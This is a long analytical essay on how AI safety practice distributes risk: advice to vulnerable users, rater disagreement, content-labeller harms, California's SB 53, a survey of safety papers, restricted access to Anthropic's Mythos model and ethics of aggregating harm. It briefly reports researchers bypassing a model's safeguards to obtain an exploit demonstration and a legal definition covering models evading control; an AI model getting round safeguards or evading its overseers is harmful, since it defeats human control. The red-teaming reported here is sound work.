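Kempermann and colleagues tested whether vulnerable people would get better advice if they described their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. They chose the facts in two ways, by asking professionals what mattered most for safety and by asking 100 regular chatbot users per topic what they would be likely to mention. The two lists largely agreed. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user.

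That result also limits how much responsibility developers can pass to users, since even people who disclose the right facts don't get fully safe advice. A chatbot could ask about the user's situation first, although users would then have to give up some privacy.

The weakest part of the study is its grader. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions by hand but did not check its scores against those of human experts. A model that reads a long list of someone's problems may lower its score even for good advice. The pattern held for all three chatbots and both subjects, but the same grader scored everything, so this consistency is only modest support. The study shows that a generic score can hide a large difference between users. Measuring that difference properly would require doctors and financial advisers to grade the same answers.

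### When raters disagree

Graders and filters learn from people's judgements, and those people disagree. Suppose ten raters judge a chatbot's answer, eight from one ethnic group and two from another. One of the eight and both of the two call the answer unsafe. The majority vote is seven to three for "safe", and the final label does not show that everyone in the smaller group objected.

Most datasets have only a few raters per item, which makes it hard to tell a real difference between groups from one careless answer. Lora Aroyo and colleagues created the DICES dataset in 2023 to make such differences visible. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the other, 60 to 70 raters from a pool of 173 in the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. The dataset keeps every individual rating, with details such as the rater's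 age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can compare groups before taking a majority vote.

More recent tests still lose this information. Sabadin and colleagues took their English hate-speech cases from a collection whose creators had kept only cases where most annotators agreed with the intended label. Unsurprisingly, individual annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on them. In the French version, annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. A filter that matched every official French label would get a perfect score while contradicting the annotators on more than half of those cases.

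Some disagreement among annotators isn't worth preserving. Another study by Sap and colleagues (2022), summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. Aroyo's team removed 19 of the 123 American raters for low-quality answers. Keeping individual ratings lets developers see who objects and ask why, but they still have to decide whose objections should count.

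Ratings also affect how chatbots write. Developers commonly use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American English than for mainstream white English. The models often scored text in African American English lower, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English.

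### Errors that safety tests don't count

A model can make dangerous mistakes in a language even when the filter for harmful requests is accurate in that language. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, gives examples from Tigrinya, which about nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Nobody had made a harmful request, so better detection of such requests would not have prevented these errors.

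In *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (2026), Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa told Rest of World that the underlying issue is "who gets to define what counts as a safety problem". She said large companies concentrate on risks such as deception, hacking and bioweapons, and pay little attention to discrimination, language failures and people's inability to get mistakes corrected. Language failures can also kill, for example when a prescription is mistranslated. Companies could reply that the first group of risks might kill far more people, but testing translations of common medical phrases would cost very little compared with addressing those risks.

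### The people who label harmful text

Safeguards also expose some workers to harm before they protect anybody. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text for a filter that would keep ChatGPT from producing toxic content. The passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in detail. Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts. All four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred.

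OpenAI replied that it took contractors' mental health seriously and had understood that Sama offered counselling and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. The workers said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. In July 2023 several former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

The main Kenyan court cases concern Facebook moderators, who did similar work for Sama. Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022 over working conditions, and about 185 moderators brought a separate case over their dismissal in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal ruled against it in September 2024. The ruling allowed the cases to proceed but did not decide whether Meta was liable. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports with diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder for more than 140 of them.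 These claimants had volunteered for assessment, so the reports can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

American moderators had an easier route to compensation. In 2020 Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators in four US states. In January 2025 contractors for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued the company in California, alleging psychological injury from working on material about violence and suicide. Scale said it would defend the case.

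A calculation of total harm could easily favour this kind of work, because a few dozen people read disturbing passages for several months and the resulting filter protects millions of users. In Hansson's terms, however, the workers were the risk-exposed, users and OpenAI were the main beneficiaries, and the two companies were the decision-makers. The workers' low pay and limited counselling weren't necessary to build the filter, so comparing the filter with no filter leaves out the most obvious alternative, building it while treating the workers better.

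Automation may reduce the exposure. OpenAI proposed in August 2023 that GPT-4 could do much of content moderation and relieve human moderators of some strain. People would still have to check its decisions, particularly in the languages and dialects where models perform worst.

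## Catastrophe thresholds and restricted access to frontier models

Elizabeth Orembo's complaint that large AI companies concentrate on dangers such as hacking and bioweapons fairly describes their published safety frameworks. These list dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the precautions the company will take if it does. Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?* that the frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control over the model. Most contain no trigger for discrimination, so a model that disadvantaged thousands of Black housing applicants usually would not set off the extra precautions required for one that could help a novice make a nerve agent.

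Companies could choose to include such harms in their frameworks. The chipmaker Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. The framework of the AI developer Cohere covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that categories of AI risk look objective but result from people's choices about what to name and measure. That is true of any list of risks, so the argument doesn't prove that these companies chose badly.

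### California's threshold

California made a similar choice in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

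Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to one of these results in a single incident:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

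- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

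Legislators could have set a different threshold. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Because the threshold applies to each incident separately, a hundred incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths without any of them qualifying. The law therefore prioritizes preventing mass deaths over scattered ones, a preference that Keeney found conflicts with sharing risks equally.

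Some very large harms don't qualify either. Wrong medical advice that killed thousands of patients one by one would involve neither a single incident nor any of the three listed behaviours. A cyberattack that a human hacker supervised throughout also appears to fall outside the definition, even if it cost billions.

The property threshold is measured in dollars, so losses to poorer people are less likely to reach it. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $1,000 from each of 900,000 households, the $900 million total would fall below the threshold, but a $1.1 billion theft from one company would meet it.

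Other laws cover many of the harms that SB 53 leaves out. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists bias, misinformation and privacy among these harms and calls them "more immediate risks". California passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of that year's laws requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. State civil-rights rules cover discrimination by automated hiring tools, and someone injured by bad advice may be able to sue for negligence. But a lawsuit usually requires the victim to discover and prove what went wrong, whereas SB 53 makes the developer look for the danger beforehand.

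SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that harm only one person. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for the most demanding duties. A high threshold lets regulators concentrate on a few companies and avoids burdening small ones. Courts can also compensate the victims of ordinary accidents, whereas a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims with nothing.

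The threshold will also affect what governments learn about AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Most of the evidence will concern the harms developers must assess. For example, they must list the languages a new model supports, but needn't report how well its safeguards work in each one. From 2027, a state department will recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

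### Harm to people in safety research

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety research has the same narrow focus. They collected the main-track papers that ten major AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. After dropping 54 without a usable abstract, they had 69,290.

A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. A second version of the model reread the 8,374 ethics and safety papers and removed those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. It also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, and how the abstract treated race.

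| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Treat race as a central or substantial topic | 0.1% | about 6% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers, slightly overtaking ethics papers.

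The coding seems fairly reliable. When a model from another company repeated it on samples, 85% of the labels for social harm matched. One of the researchers then checked the disagreements and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

The gap between 11% and 78% follows largely from the definitions, so it is much less informative than it looks. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, which is why most of them mention such harms. They defined safety papers as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and catastrophe, and did not count catastrophic risk alone as social harm. An abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore count as not mentioning harm to people.

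The same problem affects the figures on race. The coding rules classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the classes. But one of these is how often safety papers mention race, which depends on which papers the model classified as safety.

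Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 245 described the harm in the vocabulary of ethics and only three in the vocabulary of safety. This is mostly evidence about word choice, since "bias" and "discrimination" are the usual words for racial harm. Where the papers were published is more informative. The four machine-learning conferences published 76% of all the papers but only 30 of the 254 that focused on race. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254, although they accounted for only 2.5% of all the papers.

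Research on racial harm therefore seems separate from most technical safety research, even when a safety method causes the harm. Several papers found that detoxification, hate-speech filters or alignment training hurt speakers of African American English, and all were published as ethics research.

Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than on severity. Their data can't show this, because they didn't measure how severe any harm was or who would suffer most in a catastrophe.

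Only 28 safety papers (1.3%) dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the results also don't suggest that catastrophe has crowded out everything else. About 72% were on interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or alignment training. Some of these methods affect the refusals and filters that ordinary users encounter. A better test would be to read the full papers on those methods and count how many report errors separately by dialect, language or group, since abstracts may omit this.

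### Who could use Claude Mythos

A company that restricts access to a dangerous model has to decide who will benefit from it first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered it to selected defenders so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

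The 11 outside launch partners were mostly large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. The others were the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

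Organisations outside this group soon asked to join. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that within ten days, Indian payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to use the model to check their systems. In May, EU officials were also pressing for access. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* describes the first group as mainly American.

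Access widened in steps, with an interruption in June:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a related model with strong safeguards; existing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
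| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group had included too few organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company was again selecting partners by size. If only 200 organisations can get access, choosing those with the most users is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible. But it puts a rural hospital near the back of the queue, even one with nobody who can find flaws without the model.

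Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, so the first 200 were a tiny fraction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the 150 additions, which makes the selection hard for outsiders to judge. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the organisations with access.

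Euro zone banks were still waiting for access to the tool in July, when the European Central Bank told them to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks, Euronext reports. Frank Elderson of the central bank said that "lack of access is no excuse for inertia", according to Startmag. The banks had to prepare without the tool that some of their American competitors were using.

Selective access also suits the companies commercially. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that it lets them sell powerful models while keeping hacking abilities from most people. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

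### The June suspension

On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

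Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same. If so, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its models, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

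The order was aimed at foreigners, but at first Americans lost access too. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic restored it for some American organisations, but its international partners were still waiting on 30 June.

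There is little evidence of lasting damage abroad. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) describes talks about preventing sudden cutoffs that could disrupt India's public services, but records no actual harm. The suspension strengthened calls for home-grown Indian models. Others in the industry, including Nandan Nilekani, thought India should concentrate on applications, according to Outlook Business.

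A similar order could affect foreigners more in future. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If companies build such checks, the next order could cut off foreign users while Americans keep their access, and fewer American customers would then demand a quick solution.

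Ordinary programmers were affected less. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable passed those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still got an answer.

### Protection for people without access

Preventing catastrophes may help disadvantaged people most. In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Black and Hispanic Americans died at about twice the rate of white Americans after adjusting for age. An AI-assisted pandemic could easily follow the same pattern, which seriously weakens the view that concern about catastrophe serves only the privileged.

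How much it would help depends on the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 2% of a disadvantaged group and 1% of everyone else. The annual risk is

$$0.001 \times 0.02 = 2 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

for the disadvantaged group, and half that for the rest. If ordinary AI errors killed 3 per 100,000 of the disadvantaged group each year, preventing those errors would help its members more. If the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 100, its risk to them would be 20 per 100,000 and preventing it would matter far more. Nobody knows these probabilities well.

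Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that no other issue will matter once everyone is extinct. This is a strong reason to work on dangers that could kill everyone, but it can't justify a legal threshold of 50 victims, because a disaster of that size is much closer to a train crash than to extinction.

There is more direct evidence for restricting Mythos. The British government told Anthropic in April that its AI Security Institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected attackers with AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term. Releasing the model to everyone could have exposed the Indian payment companies and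 the rural hospital to many more attacks, and might well have left them worse off than having no access.

That is a good argument against an unrestricted release, though nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented. It doesn't show which defenders should get access first, because giving access to a euro zone bank is very different from giving it to anyone with a credit card. Still, each additional organisation creates another opportunity for theft or misuse, which is why Anthropic set security requirements. The advantage was also temporary, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

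Organisations without access to a restricted model can still benefit when others use it to repair shared software. Suppose two banks each have ten exploitable flaws, six in shared software and four in their own code. If selected defenders fix all the shared flaws and only the first bank can use the model to fix its own code, the first bank ends up with no flaws and the second with four. Both are safer, but the second bank could lose some of that benefit if attackers turn to it because the first has become too difficult.

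There is good evidence that people without access to Mythos benefit from repairs made with its help. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed it.

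Most repairs took longer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often look after. The maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more fixes, since it was still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, and its count may have missed some fixes already made. But several maintainers were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

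Companies that could scan and repair their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That number isn't directly comparable because it includes less serious flaws, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies not having to wait for volunteers. Finding flaws was no longer the main obstacle, so more access to Mythos would have done little to help a volunteer who already had too many bug reports.

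In August, Anthropic widened access without giving every user direct control of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code and returns only the flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Only business customers can use the service, and they pay for each scan, but Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

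## Does a safety total hide a choice, and is the choice wrong?

Anthropic had to decide openly whom Mythos would protect first. Engineers who choose a design by its safety total make the same kind of decision, often without mentioning it. The case against this practice has four premises:

1. People who work on safety report their results as totals.
2. Many different distributions of risk fit the same total.
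3. Choosing among those distributions is a value judgement.
4. Calling the result "safety" keeps that judgement from the people it affects.

If all four are true, engineers decide who will bear the remaining harm, and the people who bear it never hear the reasons or get a chance to respond.

### Omission, concealment and open choice

Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, report that experts mostly equate a technology's risk with the deaths they expect it to cause each year, while the public also cares about fairness, dread and control. But the total is seldom the only figure available. For example, NHTSA counted airbag deaths by age, and Waymo publishes separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

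The same total harm can be distributed in many ways, but this creates a conflict only when engineers have several workable designs and none is best for everybody. A developer who can remove a filter's dialect penalty with a few extra training examples, as Kim and colleagues did, doesn't have to trade one group's interests against another's.

Facts about the designs can't settle a real conflict. Choosing the lowest total is also a value judgement, because it assumes that a given harm matters equally whoever suffers it and however much risk that person already bears. Many people accept this assumption after careful thought, and calling it a value judgement doesn't show that they are wrong.

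The claim that the word "safety" hides the judgement from the people it affects is much more doubtful. The designers of the liver score probably overlooked the five-year cap's effect on younger patients rather than hid it. NHTSA made its choice openly, since it asked the public whether to favour children even if more people died overall.

Somebody conceals a choice only if they know how the risk is distributed and don't disclose it. Waymo came fairly close when it responded to a complaint about children beside a school bus by citing an average for all pedestrians, but the violations were already public. Anthropic hid who benefited when it withheld the names of 150 organisations with access to Mythos, but it didn't use a total to do it.

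Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the label "safe AI" can conceal harm. In one example, a screening system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her race or gender. The system hasn't malfunctioned or been hacked. She can't prove discrimination because she never sees the reasons, so the owner can keep calling the system safe. The article gives little evidence of how often companies use the label this way.

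Deepak P. distinguishes transparency about a system's code and data, about its objective, and about its individual decisions. Of the three, publishing the objective would probably best expose a choice about who bears the risk. A patient group was able to predict the harm to younger patients just from knowing about the liver score's five-year cap.

### Why people might want the lowest total

The choice hidden in a safety total can still be the right one. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that a fair-minded person should judge social arrangements as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. That person's risk equals the average risk behind the safety total, because their chance of being in each group matches the group's share of the population. In the earlier example of a million people, their risk is 10 per 100,000 under design 1 and 9 per 100,000 under design 2.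 They would choose design 2 however cautious they are, because when the only possible outcomes are harm and no harm, anyone who wants to avoid harm prefers the smaller chance of it.

People are sometimes in roughly this position. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Fried discusses a town that must decide whether its ambulance may speed. Speeding will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. If the residents have no idea who will be a patient and who a pedestrian, each is five times as likely to be saved by the speeding as to be killed by it, so all of them have reason to allow it.

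Ignoring the numbers also leads to more deaths on average. Suppose a rescuer can reach either five people on one rock or one person on another before the tide comes in. One person dies if the rescuer goes to the five, but the expected number of deaths is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 if the rescuer tosses a coin.

Harsanyi's argument is much weaker once people know which group they are in. A member of group B knows that design 2 raises her risk from 10 to 36 per 100,000, so we can't tell her that the design is in her interest. We can ask her to set aside what she knows and judge impartially, but she may reasonably ask why she should be bound by an equal chance that she never had.

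Fried accepts that such cases are an exception. One of her examples is a group of Amish farmers who live under a flight path and get almost nothing from air travel. She thinks the exception is rare for bodily harm, because we usually don't know who faces more risk than average or can't act on the information.

That may be too optimistic. With airbags and donated livers, somebody had identified the group at risk before the policy took effect. Researchers can also find out fairly easily which dialects a filter penalises. As engineers measure risk in more detail, fewer people remain in the position Harsanyi imagined.

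Adding up risks over a whole lifetime makes some of these cases look fairer. The original airbags endangered children but protected adults, and most children go on to spend decades as adults, so the airbags may have reduced nearly everyone's lifetime risk. That didn't justify keeping a design that killed children unnecessarily. But most people keep their dialect for life, and a person who needs a liver at 27 may not live to get the higher priority that the score gives at 60. Fried supports some form of lifetime accounting, but points out that its defenders haven't settled which activities to include.

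### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists have another way to justify an unequal outcome. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

In Fried's example, a region can put a toxic waste dump near a poor town, which she calls Poorville, or near a richer one. Suppose the Poorville site saves everyone else $10 million, and Poorville's residents would want $4 million to accept it. The site passes the test because the winners could pay the residents and still be $6 million better off. It passes even if the winners keep the whole $10 million and Poorville is left $4 million worse off. The residents are complaining about that actual loss, and a payment they never received doesn't answer their complaint.

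The test also tends to steer hazards towards poor people. They will usually accept less money for the same danger, and a dump takes less off the value of land that is already cheap.

Real payments would answer part of the complaint. But Poorville might refuse any realistic offer if the threat to health were serious enough, and nobody can compensate the dead. Defenders of the test sometimes reply that gains and losses even out over many projects. That is true only if different people lose each time, and the next incinerator will probably go near Poorville for the same reasons the dump did.

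Kaldor himself regarded the question of whether to pay the losers as a political one, on which economists had no special authority.

### Refusing to add up harms

Some philosophers object to adding up harms at all. John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer who can save either five people on one rock or one person on another has no duty to save the five, because each person can lose only their own life. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of being saved.

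This is hard to accept, even from the point of view of the six. Before they knew who would be on which rock, each would have a 5 in 6 chance of survival if the rescuer always went to the larger group, but only a 1 in 2 chance if the rescuer flipped a coin.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is more moderate. His view, contractualism, is that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf. We compare one person's complaint with another's, and the number of people on each side can matter only to break a tie. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, in severe pain. Freeing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for twenty minutes, but waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, even if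 hundreds of millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

Contractualism considers the objections of each neighbour of a polluting factory, which a total leaves out. But it has difficulty with risk, because almost any useful activity might kill someone. Fried imagines a city that wants to build a stadium. The city expects four passers-by to die during construction if it spends $1 million on precautions, two if it spends $10 million, and one if it spends $50 billion. No amount of spending would reduce the expected deaths to zero.

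If the city gives the eventual victim's complaint its full weight, no spectator's enjoyment can outweigh it, and the city never builds the stadium. Scanlon avoids this result by permitting projects whose builders take reasonable precautions. But anyone who calls spending $10 million on precautions reasonable is willing to pay $4.5 million for each of the first two lives saved, but not almost $50 billion for the third. Fried suspects that judging precautions this way is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

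Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, offers a way out, which is to discount each person's complaint by the probability that the harm will happen to them. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the idea with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

| | Result | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
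| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 0 | A paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children, known in advance, die | 1,000 | Certain death |

Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected deaths, so a safety total ranks them equally. Frick ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last. If a healthy life is worth 10 to a child and a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to every child, more than the 8 they would get from vaccine 1. We could tell every child given vaccine 2, including those who later die, that we did what was best for them on the information we had, but we couldn't say this to the thousand children whom vaccine 3 is certain not to protect.

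Rüger objects that Frick's theory makes too much depend on what we happen to know. Suppose a test has identified the thousand children, but a computer failure destroys the results before anyone sees them. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick's theory permits vaccine 3. Yet the same thousand children will die, and Rüger can't see how losing the results could make that acceptable.

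This objection is important for safety work because a company could make its product easier to justify by not finding out whom it harms. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance is an excuse only when there are justifiable limits on what we can be expected to spend on finding out. Testing a filter in a few dialects is cheap, so a developer who skipped it couldn't use ignorance as an excuse.

Discounting can also protect the wrong person. In a case Fried takes from Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred people are working in a field with a hidden mine. A bystander can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If the bystander does nothing, one of the workers, nobody knows which, will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Discounted by the 1-in-100 chance of injury, each worker's complaint is only a tenth as strong as the bystander's, so the bystander may leave the mine armed. Most people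 would find that absurd. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people before saving a few people from the same harm for certain.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory like Frick's can't explain why victims of ordinary risky activities should receive compensation.

Fried concludes that contractualists can't avoid aggregation. If they judge a policy by everyone's prospects beforehand, they usually choose roughly what they would by comparing totals. Judging it by the fate of the eventual victim would force them to forbid nearly everything. The argument is convincing when people share a risk roughly equally.

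But Fried herself says that giving special weight to people who face more risk beforehand is a clearly viable alternative to ordinary aggregation. Her main worry is how far to take this, since many public works place most of their burdens on one group, and giving every such group a veto would soon stop most building. So her argument does little to support design 2. Choosing the lowest total harm is reasonable when nobody can tell who will suffer it, but otherwise the people exposed to it are owed a further reason for the choice.

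### Engineers measure, legislatures decide

Engineers might reply that their job is to measure risks, and that elected governments should decide who bears them and give the reason, because they have the authority to favour one group over another. This division of labour is attractive, since no one elected a software team to decide how much a cyclist's safety matters compared with a passenger's. But it works only if governments see the figures for each group while they still have a choice, because taxing the people who benefit from a bad design and compensating those it harms can't bring back anyone it has killed.

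In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) argue that developers make many of these choices early, because a model's design and training data limit which values anyone can pursue with it later. Their main example is Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. It wrongly matched several members, 40% of whom were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

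Both sides had a point. Amazon could recommend a threshold, but it sold a tool that let customers choose their own, which left innocent people exposed to whatever threshold a police force picked.

Dobbe and his co-authors conclude that developers have a responsibility to take a political stance. That goes too far if it means engineers should settle disputes between groups on their own. A more modest duty would be for developers to tell the public what they chose and whom it affects, so that a government could overrule them.

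Measurement itself also involves choices. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power", since a different definition is likely to put a different solution at the top of the list. Kunreuther and Slovic give the example of coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal, while deaths per employee rose slightly. The two measures are related by

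$$\text{deaths per ton} = \frac{\text{deaths per miner}}{\text{tons per miner}}$$

If each miner produces twice as much coal and is 5% more likely to die, deaths per ton fall by 47.5%. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will see this as great progress, but the miners' union won't. Kunreuther and Slovic go further and deny that "objective risk" exists. The example doesn't support that claim, because deaths per ton and deaths per miner are both matters of fact. But someone has to choose which rate to emphasise, and that choice favours either coal buyers or miners.

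Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that when one research community handles fairness and another handles alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), both can miss problems that span the two fields. Filters that penalise a dialect are a likely example.

### Stretching the word "safety"

Asking safety engineers to deal with fairness too might make their job impossibly broad. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term "concept creep" from psychology, where it describes the gradual widening of words for harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, and now includes shunning a colleague at work. They find that "safety" in AI has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects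 on people's mood.

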